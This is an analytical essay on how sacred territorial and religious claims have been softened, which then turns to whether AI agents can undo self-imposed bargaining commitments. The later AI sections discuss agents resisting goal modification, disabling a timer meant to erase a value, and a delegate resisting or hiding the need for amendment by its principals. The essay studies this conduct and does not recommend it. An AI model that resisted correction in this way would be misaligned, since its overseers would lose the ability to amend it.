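Holders of a sacred claim can also keep a goal but postpone it. Atran and Axelrod cite Stalin, who in the 1920s put communism in one country ahead of the worldwide victory that Lenin had expected soon.

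Ireland did something similar with its claim to Northern Ireland, which had stayed in the United Kingdom when the rest of the island left. Article 2 of the 1937 Irish constitution defined the national territory as the whole island. Unionists, who wanted Northern Ireland to stay British, objected strongly to this, and from the late 1960s a conflict that killed about 3,500 people put pressure on everyone involved. Only Irish voters could change the constitution, and in May 1998, 94% of those who voted approved new wording as part of the Belfast Agreement. The new text expresses the nation's "firm will" to unite the people of the island, but only peacefully and with the consent of a majority in each part.

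In return, Britain repealed the 1920 law that had partitioned Ireland and agreed to allow unification if majorities voted for it. Irish nationalists in the north got a share in government, and ministers from both parts of the island would meet in a joint council. The new wording took effect only in December 1999, on the day the new institutions started work, so Ireland kept its claim until it received what it had bargained for.

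Postponing a claim reassures the other side only if the claim can't later be pursued by force. Sheikh Ahmed Yasin, the founder of Hamas, offered Israel a ten-year truce, or *hudna*, if it withdrew from all the land it captured in 1967 and a Palestinian state was created. He said the truce could be renewed for as long as a century but would never mean recognising Israel. Ami Ayalon, a former head of Israel's internal security agency, told Atran and Axelrod that such a truce could allow dialogue if it banned military preparation and left some future recognition open. Many Israelis thought Hamas would use the time to rearm. The Irish text addresses this worry by making the goal conditional on consent.

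### Recognition first, money afterwards

In 1870 Italian troops took Rome, the last of the lands that the popes had ruled for more than a thousand years. Pius IX argued that a pope could not be subject to any state, and that he had no right to give away territory he held in trust for the Church. The next year the Italian parliament offered him the use of the Vatican, the honours due to a sovereign and a yearly income. He refused, partly because parliament could also take these things away. His successors kept up the protest, and for decades the papacy told Italian Catholics not to vote in national elections.

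In February 1929, Pius XI and Mussolini settled the 59-year dispute between the papacy and Italy. As pope, Pius could decide what the Church's independence required, and he accepted that 44 hectares would be enough if he ruled them as a sovereign. He recognised Italy with Rome as its capital. In return, the Church received 750 million lire, state bonds with a face value of another billion, and a privileged position in Italian schools and marriage law. Mussolini gained the support of many Catholics. The papacy had refused money when the Italian parliament offered it as a grant, but accepted it as part of a treaty between sovereigns.

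Atran and Axelrod describe the same order of events between Israel and West Germany. Israel badly needed money in 1951, but it and the World Jewish Congress refused to discuss compensation for the property of murdered Jews until Germany publicly declared contrition. That September, after negotiations over the wording, Chancellor Konrad Adenauer acknowledged the "immeasurable suffering" of the Jews in a speech to parliament. Atran and Axelrod consider the speech half-hearted because it claimed that most Germans had abhorred the crimes, but it was enough to begin reconciliation, and reparations followed.

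In experiments by Ginges and colleagues, added money made absolutists angrier and symbolic concessions made them less angry. Symbolic concessions may make payment acceptable more than they replace it. When Atran and Axelrod put similar trades to leaders, Musa Abu Marzouk, the deputy chairman of Hamas, rejected substantial American aid in exchange for giving up the right of return. He said an apology was important "but only as a beginning", because Palestinians had also lost houses and land. Benjamin Netanyahu, then Israel's opposition leader, said he would want changes to Palestinian textbooks and to the border as well as recognition.

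An apology can also make matters worse. The American apology for the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib blamed a few soldiers, and many Arabs and Muslims angrily dismissed it. China dismissed Japan's apologies for wartime atrocities after Prime Minister Koizumi visited a shrine that honours convicted war criminals among the dead.

### Putting one sacred value ahead of another

In 1852 leaders of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints announced that God had commanded plural marriage in a revelation that their founder, Joseph Smith, recorded in 1843. Congress banned the practice in US territories in 1862. Courts eventually sent about a thousand men to prison, and in 1887 Congress dissolved the church as a legal corporation and ordered the seizure of much of its property. The Supreme Court upheld the seizure in May 1890.

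That September the church's president, Wilford Woodruff, issued a Manifesto advising members not to enter any marriage that the law forbade. Members regard their president as a prophet, so he could end a practice that a revelation had begun. He later told them God had shown him that the church would lose its temples if the practice continued, and with them the rites it performed for the living and the dead. He thus presented a choice between two sacred things. Tetlock found that people can accept such a choice as tragic, whereas they would reject exchanging something sacred for money.

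The church kept the 1843 revelation in its scriptures. Over the next few years its members received pardons, the government returned the church's property, and in 1896 Utah became a state. The retreat came 38 years after the public announcement, and it was incomplete. Some leaders went on authorising new plural marriages until a second declaration in 1904, and breakaway groups still practise plural marriage.

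Congress could not have bought this concession, but it could threaten something the church valued more. The same method would fail against an agent that has adopted only one sacred value, because an opponent could threaten nothing the agent valued more.

Leaders sometimes rank their values this way intending it to be temporary. Atran and Axelrod mention that Abraham Lincoln was willing to postpone emancipation to save the Union, and that David Ben-Gurion accepted a partition that left Israel without Jerusalem or historical Judea to gain a state. Ben-Gurion too meant the concession to be provisional, yet late in life he argued against settling the West Bank and Gaza.

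### Keeping the rule and multiplying the exceptions

The medieval Church forbade usury, meaning any charge for the loan itself. In 1179 a Church council denied usurers communion and Christian burial, and another in 1311–12 declared it heresy to insist that usury was not a sin. The pressure to relax the ban came from trade and from rulers and popes who needed to borrow, not from an opponent bargaining with the Church.

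Theologians and canon lawyers responded by narrowing what counted as usury. A merchant who lent 100 coins for a year could not charge for the loan itself, but many of these scholars came to accept that he could ask for compensation if lending had cost him five coins of profit elsewhere. In 1515 a council allowed charitable pawnshops to charge for their running costs. As late as 1745 Benedict XIV restated the ban on usury, but he allowed charges on separate grounds like these. In the 1820s and 1830s Roman officials told confessors not to trouble people who lent at the legal rate. The change took more than six centuries, and it gave borrowers and lenders a working credit market without the Church ever having to say that its councils had been wrong.

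Atran and Axelrod argue that religious rules are well suited to reinterpretation because believers can agree that a rule is absolute while disagreeing about how it applies. Breaking the Sabbath was punishable by death in biblical times, and Jews in Jerusalem now argue over whether God allows them to drive on it. Such change is too slow to help a bargainer much unless the bargainer can start from an exception that some believers already accept.

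### How homelands shrink

Political competition can wear away a claim without any negotiation over it. In *How Homelands Change*, Shelef (2020) studied every ethnic homeland that lost territory between 1945 and 1996 and tracked whether people in the country kept describing the lost land as part of the homeland. He used survival analysis, which estimates how likely a claim is to end at each point if it has lasted until then. Countries that had been democracies for longer were less likely to keep their claims, even after he accounted for other likely causes.

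Shelef explains this by analogy with evolution. For a claim to fade, some parties must describe the homeland without the lost land, they must do better than their rivals, and others must have time to copy them. Suppose a party stops mentioning a lost province to form a coalition with a partner that wants trade with the new owner. If the coalition wins elections, rivals have a reason to stop mentioning the province too, and after a few decades no major party claims it, without anyone having to persuade the original believers. Shelef adds in *Conclusion* (2020), the last chapter of his book on homelands, that drawing a new border is usually not enough by itself to end a claim.

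The argument a party uses to justify a claim can also limit that claim later. Shelef and Koo (2021), in *Homelands and Nationalism*, give the example of West Germany's Christian Democrats, who based their claims on international law and self-determination. These principles helped justify reunion with the Saar and East Germany, but made it harder to claim the former German lands east of the Oder and Neisse rivers once Poland had become a democracy. A claim based on history or religion is easier to keep after the people who lived on the land have gone.

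Shelef and Koo add that a homeland can make a settlement easier by limiting what nationalists want. Similarly, if A holds exactly 70 units sacred, B can count on keeping the other 30. Shelef had earlier found less conflict over lost land after a country stopped calling it part of the homeland, although Shelef and Koo caution that observational studies can't fully establish cause.

Outside pressure may matter more than Shelef allows. The historian Zachary Lockman raised this objection to an earlier book by Shelef about Israel, in a 2011 review for the Middle East research publisher MERIP. Labor Zionists at first claimed land east of the Jordan River and in southern Lebanon. Shelef argues that they dropped these claims because more modest ones won them wider support. Lockman replies that the Labor Zionists depended on British protection and had little choice once Britain had separated Transjordan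 from Palestine in 1921–22.

Lockman also thinks a party can give up part of a claim to protect the rest. Shelef took Israel's withdrawal from Gaza in 2005 as evidence that the Likud party's idea of the homeland had changed, but Lockman points to the argument that Ariel Sharon withdrew to make Israel's control of the West Bank permanent. An opponent who takes such a concession as a sign of general softening could badly misjudge what comes next.

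### Paying to soften one's own side

Eswaran and Neary (2018), in *On the Resolution of Conflicts Over Sacred Goods*, model leaders who campaign to soften their own people's values so that negotiation becomes possible. In the model, two groups hold the same piece of land sacred. Neither will accept money for it, and neither will negotiate unless both groups have made some sacrifice. If they don't negotiate, they fight, and each group's share depends on how much effort it puts in and how effective that effort is.

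Suppose the land is 100 units and the groups are equally strong. If they fight, each ends up with 50 units of land but spends the equivalent of 25 on fighting, so it is left with 25. If they negotiate, a mediator divides the land, and nobody pays for a war. A's share of the land is then

s × (s + 2γ(1 − s))

where s is the share A would win by fighting and γ is the weight, from 0 to 1, that the mediator puts on A's gains compared with B's. If the mediator is neutral, γ is one half and the formula reduces to s. Each group therefore gets exactly the land it would have won in a war, without the cost of the war.

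Before this, each group decides how much to spend on the campaign among its own people. The chance that they negotiate is

1 − e^(−λK)

where K is the smaller of the two campaigns and λ measures how well campaigning works. Only the smaller campaign counts, because one group's sacrifice achieves nothing if the other makes none. The group with less to gain, relative to what campaigning costs it, therefore sets the limit. If G is that group's gain from a deal divided by its cost per unit of campaigning, the best chance of negotiation is 1 − 1/(λG), or zero if λG is below 1.

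The table uses λ = 0.2, so each unit that both groups spend removes about 18% of the remaining chance of war. In the last two rows, B's cost per unit of effort is four times A's, for both fighting and campaigning.

| Strength | Mediator's weight on A | Land in a deal (A, B) | Best chance of a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 50, 50 | 80% |
| Equal | 80% | 65, 35 | 50% |
| Equal | 90% | 70, 30 | 0% |
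| A stronger | 50% | 80, 20 | 0% |
| A stronger | 20% | 70, 30 | 22% |

With the most biased mediator, B would still get 30 units from a deal and only 25 from a war. If the land were ordinary, B would agree at once. But a gain of 5 units is too small to justify any campaign to change its people's minds, so the groups fight.

A neutral mediator can fail too. When A is much stronger, B would gain 16 units from the neutral deal, but each unit of campaigning lowers B's payoff by 4 and raises its expected gains by at most 3.2. Only a mediator who favours B can bring about talks, and A then has to accept about 70 units of land when it could win 80 in a war. With secular goods, great inequality might instead bring a quick settlement, since the stronger side could buy out the weaker one with a small payment.

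These are the best outcomes the model allows. The groups could also get stuck doing nothing, because neither gains by campaigning alone. Eswaran and Neary treat the land as divisible and reject lexical priorities as a description of most sacred values, so their model doesn't cover an agent that would refuse every substitute, whatever it lost by refusing.

A leader's campaign to reframe a sacred claim can consist of a few words. A member of the US National Security Council told Atran and Axelrod that Sharon regretted berating the Gaza settlers for wasting money and endangering soldiers, and realised too late that he should have called them Zionist heroes making another sacrifice.

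Ireland kept its constitutional claim to Northern Ireland until the 1998 vote, although Eswaran and Neary, who apply the model to the conflict, say it dropped the claim in the Anglo-Irish Agreement of 1985. In that agreement, the British and Irish governments accepted that Northern Ireland's status would change only with the consent of its majority. The largest Irish concession therefore came as part of the final bargain, whereas in the model the sacrifices come before the talks. The Oslo process fits the model's order better. Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization recognised each other in 1993, and the negotiations that followed collapsed in 2000.

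Eswaran and Neary attribute that collapse, and the failure of the power-sharing arrangements of the 1980s, to λ being too low. Nobody measured λ beforehand, so this describes the failures without testing the model. The settlements in Rome and Utah don't fit the model well, because it predicts that great inequality makes a deal unlikely, yet the weaker side did most of the softening in both.

### Jerusalem and Ayodhya

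In July 2000 President Clinton brought Israel's prime minister, Ehud Barak, and the Palestinian leader, Yasser Arafat, to Camp David, where one of the hardest issues was the Temple Mount in Jerusalem. Both sides were under pressure to end decades of conflict. The Americans proposed several ways of sharing the site, including one that would make the Palestinians its custodians while Israel kept sovereignty. By several accounts, Arafat answered that the site belonged to all Muslims and that he had no right to give it up. Barak's coalition had already fallen apart over the concessions he might make. The historian Martin Bunton, whom Eswaran and Neary quote, writes that neither leader had made much effort to prepare his people for compromise.

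Israel and the Palestinians came closer on refugees at Taba in January 2001. The Palestinians formally insisted that Israel accept moral and legal responsibility for the displacement of 1948, but Atran and Axelrod report that they played this down when Israel offered to express some responsibility and let a limited number of refugees return. However, Clinton was leaving office, Barak was about to lose to Sharon, and the new leaders didn't want their rivals' deal. On Jerusalem, Atran and Axelrod suggest that Palestinians might come to take "The Holy", their name for the city, to mean its Arab suburbs and part of the sacred site. Israel might then accept a Palestinian capital there, but nobody has yet persuaded both publics of this reading.

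Many Hindus believe that a sixteenth-century mosque in Ayodhya stood on the birthplace of the god Ram. Activists placed idols inside it in 1949, and about 2,000 people died in the riots that followed its destruction in 1992. In 2010 a court tried to divide the site between two Hindu parties and a Muslim one, and all three appealed. Court-ordered mediation failed in 2019. That November the Supreme Court gave the whole site to the Hindu side and ordered the government to give Muslims five acres elsewhere. The Muslim board that had brought the case accepted the land, although other Muslim groups said that a mosque's site could never be exchanged.

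The dispute at Ayodhya ended 70 years after the idols appeared. No one reinterpreted the Hindu claim, and its holders got everything they had asked for. Such a result would encourage a bargainer to make a claim sacred, though a court imposed it rather than the other side conceding.

### What known successes leave out

In all five cases of change, the holders kept some of their language and recognised someone who could say what it meant. De Valera could speak for his party, Irish voters for their constitution, Woodruff for his church, and the papacy for its territory and, with its councils, for the rule on usury. At Jerusalem and Ayodhya, nobody could speak for all the believers. A claim may be able to soften if its holders have an accepted interpreter and can keep some of their language.

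But these cases are well known because they worked. Suppose that 100 leaders try to soften a sacred claim, that 80 of them keep the old words, and that one attempt in ten succeeds whether or not the words are kept. Eight of the ten successes will have kept the words, and someone who studied only those ten would conclude that keeping the words helped, because the 72 leaders who kept them and failed would be missing. Choosing cases by outcome also hides how far the change came from defeat, since de Valera had lost a war, the popes had lost Rome, and Woodruff's church was losing its property.

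Shelef avoids part of this problem by including claims that have lasted, such as China's to Taiwan and Syria's to the Golan Heights. A comparable study of negotiated reinterpretations would have to record every attempt, including those that led to leaders losing their followers or being killed. Anwar Sadat of Egypt visited Jerusalem in 1977 and made peace with Israel two years later, and Egyptian extremists killed him in 1981. Yitzhak Rabin of Israel signed the Oslo Accords, and an Israeli extremist killed him in 1995. Sadat's treaty has lasted but Rabin's peace process has not, so a leader's assassination doesn't show whether the concession failed.

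## Can an artificial agent undo a commitment it has built into itself?

An agent A that can choose its values could also plan in advance how to drop them, whereas most people in the historical cases inherited their claims and had to find a way out later. But if the other agent, B, can read this plan, B may wait for A to be released from its commitment instead of conceding. Anything that makes the commitment easier to undo also makes it easier for B to hold out.

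Suppose A demands 70 of the 100 units, and its commitment includes an exit that opens with probability r after B refuses but before they fight. If the exit opens, they split evenly. B gets 30 by conceding and averages 10 + 40r by refusing, so it refuses if r is more than one half. Similarly, if the exit opens on a known date, B refuses if that date is soon enough. The last column of the table assumes, as before, that each month of delay shrinks B's gain over a fight by a tenth.

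| A demands | B gets by conceding | B refuses if the chance of release is above | B waits if release comes within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 75% | 2.7 months |
| 70 | 30 | 50% | 6.6 months |
| 85 | 15 | 12.5% | 20 months |

An exit within these limits doesn't weaken A's position, and it helps if A has misjudged its opponent. If A demands 70 with a 40% chance of release, a flexible B still concedes. If B has also bound itself to 70, A can take the remaining 30 if it is released, so A averages 18 units instead of 10.

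This works only if B can't affect the chance of release, for instance by faking evidence that it is unable to concede.

### Why the changed agent would resist release

Before A adopts the value, it needs to plan how to give it up, because afterwards it probably won't want to. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their goals from modification. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) explains that an agent has reason to do this because it is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them in the future.

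Both allow for exceptions, including bargaining. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes an agent that, like A, changes its goals so it can hold out for $80 of a $100 prize, because it expects the change to serve its old goals.

The same reasoning then leads A to keep its new value. If someone offers to restore A's old goals so that it can accept 50 units, A judges the offer by the value it holds now and turns it down. A would have accepted under its old goals, but it no longer holds them.

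Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalise the argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. They show that an agent won't change its goals harmfully if it foresees the effects of the change and judges them by its current goals. An agent that doesn't do both might. In their example, a chess program finds a bug that lets it replace its goal with one that is always fully satisfied, and from then on it only has to stop anyone from changing the goal back. If A were built like this program, it could easily drop a burdensome sacred value, but B would then have no reason to believe that A would keep it.

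It is less clear how far this applies to real systems. *AI prediction case study 5* finds strong evidence in Omohundro's paper that an AI could end up with the drives he describes, but this is weaker than the claim that an AI very likely would.

An agent may also give up some of its goals to keep the rest. According to Self-Aware Systems' *rational agents have universal drives* (2013), defeated military systems would rather accept changes that keep some of their original goals than be destroyed. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), a machine that wants only paperclips obeys an order to care about ecosystems instead, because it expects that obeying will produce more paperclips than refusing. So if A holds seven provinces sacred and expects to lose them all in a war, it might let someone rewrite it to care about only four. But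 if A regards anything short of all seven as worthless, nobody can offer it a reason to change.

A can avoid this resistance by building an end date into the value itself. If the value forbids A to accept less than 70 units before 1 January, A has no reason to object to settling for less than 70 once January comes, because the value no longer applies. But if the value has no end date and A's earlier self installed a timer to erase it on 1 January, A has a reason to find the timer and disable it.

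Miller and colleagues describe a secret version of the timer, a hidden virus that would return an agent to its old goals. They expect changed agents to spend resources searching for such viruses. Other agents will also suspect a hidden virus, which makes a change of goals less convincing even if there is none.

### Does it matter whether A remembers why?

Suppose one copy of A remembers adopting its sacred value to win a larger share, and another copy has lost that memory. Both would refuse 50 units. Bostrom gives a human parallel. Someone deciding to have a child may not like children but still predict that they will love this one for its own sake. Most parents who remember making that prediction don't love the child any less.

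Memory affects how well A can guard its value. The copy that remembers knows what its earlier self wanted and can guess where that self might have hidden a way to undo the change. The agent in Miller and colleagues' story also considers that its earlier self may have given it false memories.

Memory also matters if A cares where its values came from. Bostrom notes that an agent may have goals about its own goals, such as wanting to be motivated by compassion. If A wants to hold only values that it did not adopt as a tactic, the copy without the memory could lose its sacred value if it saw the old records. B would then have a reason to show it the records or forge some. The copy that remembers could not have kept both this wish and the sacred value, so its designer would have had to remove the wish.

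Forgetting makes A look more sincere to an inspector, but it also removes information A would need to apply some exit conditions. If the value lapses "when it has served its purpose", a copy of A without the memory doesn't know what the purpose was. An exit condition based on a date, or on another fact A can check, would work with or without the memory.

### Five exits and who could abuse them

An expiry date doesn't make A's refusal less credible if B can't wait that long. It also lets A sell the valley later if someone offers 150 units, which a permanent value would prevent. If the expiry date is close, B can stall until it passes, for instance by raising one procedural dispute after another. If A is free to renew the value, it can mislead B about how long its refusal will last. Anyone who can tamper with A's clock can end the value early or extend it.

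A could instead agree to release itself if B verifiably does the same. This exit works after the commitments bind, whereas the registry's delay catches a clash beforehand. If A promised to withdraw regardless of what B did, B could take 70. With mutual release, B gets 50, more than the 30 it would get by conceding. Any opponent that can bind itself will therefore do so, and A will win extra units only from opponents that can't. If both parties have this exit, they end up with 50 each, the same as if neither had made a commitment.

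B could cheat by releasing one copy of itself while another copy stays bound and controls its resources. Checking B's release is therefore as hard as checking its commitment. If B fools A, A gets 30 units.

An interpreter is a third party, C, with the power to say what A's value requires. If the value consists of protecting whatever C rules to be sacred, A has no reason to resist a new ruling. But a ruling that lets A accept 50 units instead of 70 is worth 20 to B, so B could pay C up to 20 for it. A could prevent this by forbidding C to rule until the bargain is over. C could then correct A's later mistakes about the valley but couldn't stop a fight. C might also abuse its position by ruling that its own property is sacred, so that A would protect it for free.

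A principal, such as a government whose ministers send an AI delegate to negotiate, may keep the power to amend the delegate's values. As with a successor that its maker can call back, the delegate's firmness then helps the ministers only if amending it takes a long time or would damage them at home. Anyone who stole the ministers' credentials could also amend the delegate, and B could get it amended by coercing them. If the delegate has come to value the province for its own sake, it has a reason to resist amendment or hide that it needs amending, so the ministers have to design it from the start to accept amendments.

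Finally, A and B could renegotiate once each sees that the other is bound. As with the fallback lists described earlier, each would accept only settlements that give the other no more than the 30 units it would have got by conceding. Each can then take 30 units, leaving the remaining 40 unused.

This exit protects A's leverage against an opponent that has already seen its commitment, since B gets 30 whether it concedes or binds itself. But if both choose without seeing the other's choice, the less damaging clash again encourages them to commit, because staying flexible now never earns more than binding oneself. Both therefore bind themselves and get 30 each, less than the 40 they averaged in the game of Chicken without this exit. Either party could also cheat by arranging to collect the unused 40 units later.

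### Do the human ways out have counterparts?

People often escaped sacred claims by reinterpreting their vague wording. Even an exactly specified rule may leave room for this, because its terms still have to refer to things in the world. Miller and colleagues point out that an agent would struggle to write a rule against giving in to blackmail. The rule would have to distinguish an opponent who insists on $80 of the $100 from one who reasonably asks for $50, and from a barista who won't hand over a coffee until the customer pays $3.95.

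An agent may also have to restate its goals when its understanding of the world changes, as Bostrom mentions in a note. Suppose A holds a river valley sacred and the river changes course. A has to decide whether the value follows the water or the land, and B might influence that decision by supplying the maps. But if A wants only to protect the valley, it would look for the reading that protects it best and would have no reason to choose one that makes a compromise easier. De Valera, by contrast, wanted to enter parliament and needed a reading of the oath that would let him.

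Human claims also fade as new generations take over. But copies of an AI system don't age, and an agent that designs its own successor would normally pass its values on. Bostrom suggests that for agents that can copy themselves and swap memories, keeping the same goals might matter more to survival than keeping the same body. A developer that trains a new system is more likely to lose the value than an agent that designs its own successor. Torges, in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, notes that even the same training procedure can produce systems that make decisions differently, because of random differences at the start.

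Competition might wear away agents' values much faster than it does those of political parties. Miller and colleagues consider many agents that have the same technology and compete for the resources they need to survive. If agents do better by reshaping their goals to influence others, any agent that keeps much of its original goals dies out. Such competition could remove a sacred value that makes its holder hard to deal with, but it could also spread one that wins concessions.

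An artificial agent can have an accepted interpreter, as the Latter-day Saints did, and one ruling could change every copy at once without creating breakaway groups. But the authority of A's interpreter may come only from holding a particular digital key, so a thief could take over the role more easily than an outsider could have taken Woodruff's place.

### Value lock-in

Writers on the long-term future use "value lock-in" to describe what happens when one set of values controls the future and nothing remains that could change it. A value adopted for a single negotiation could become locked in this way. Miller and colleagues argue that an agent has little reason to change its goals once it is by far the most powerful agent around, because it no longer needs others to treat it well. If A's sacred value helps it become that powerful, A no longer faces the bargaining situation that led it to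 adopt the value, or any opponent who could give it a reason to drop the value.

Bostrom mentions a smaller case, in which a superintelligent agent without serious rivals has committed itself never to develop some technology and remains bound even if developing it would now be convenient.

The longer a value lasts, the more likely it is to outlive its usefulness. Suppose that in each decade A has a 10% chance of learning something that would have led its original self to drop the value. Over a century, the chance that this happens at least once is about 65%, and if A has no way to undo the commitment, it will go on defending the value anyway.

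Agents can lock in their attitudes to decision theory as well as their goals. DiGiovanni writes that these attitudes, such as whether to be updateless, don't correct themselves, so what future AIs are willing to agree to may depend on the attitudes that earlier AIs or people happened to have. He hopes to produce a checklist of simple warning signs that AIs and their overseers could consult before making a commitment they can't undo, but he allows that it might not help much if most of the danger comes from broad pressures to commit first.

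### Can developers do better than their successors?

Torges rejects the idea that it is safer to leave these problems to more capable AI systems, partly because training may already have fixed how those systems bargain. Even if it hasn't, the systems would have to choose a standard of fairness, and any choice would favour one of them. Bargaining over the standard would itself require a standard. Torges accepts that many systems might reason their way to an acceptable agreement but doubts that training will reliably produce such systems.

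Developers may find agreement easier because they know less about who would gain from it. Suppose two developers must choose between a rule that gives the stronger system 70 units and a rule that splits the 100 evenly. If each thinks its system is equally likely to be the stronger, both expect 50 under either rule and care only about avoiding a clash. But if one developer is 80% sure that its system will be stronger, it expects 62 under the first rule and has a reason to hold out for it. This advantage shrinks as it becomes clearer which system will be stronger.

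Torges adds that people tend to fear a catastrophe more than they value a larger share of an enormous prize, which should make them more willing to settle. They may also not know what the best deals look like, so they have less reason to hold out for a particular one.

Developers could agree on how to train their systems, for instance by using the same instructions for high-stakes negotiations, or they could build one system together. Shared training rules would be mostly self-enforcing, since a developer that departed from them would risk a clash that harmed it too. A joint system would remove the need for separate systems to bargain but would be harder to govern. Torges knows of no case in which rivals merged their projects to solve this kind of coordination problem. Rivals have usually preferred agreements and conventions.

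Agreement is far from certain. In a close race, each developer may settle its system's behaviour before seeing what the other has done. If they release new versions repeatedly, each may tolerate a clash between early versions in the hope that the other will adapt. Developers unaware of the problem may solve it only by accident.

Developers could also build in rigid demands without realising it, and a developer that understands bargaining power might see an opportunity in doing so first. If only one developer insists that its system be able to exit its commitments, that system may have to accept 30 units from a rival that demands 70, whereas each system can expect 50 if both developers insist on mutual release.
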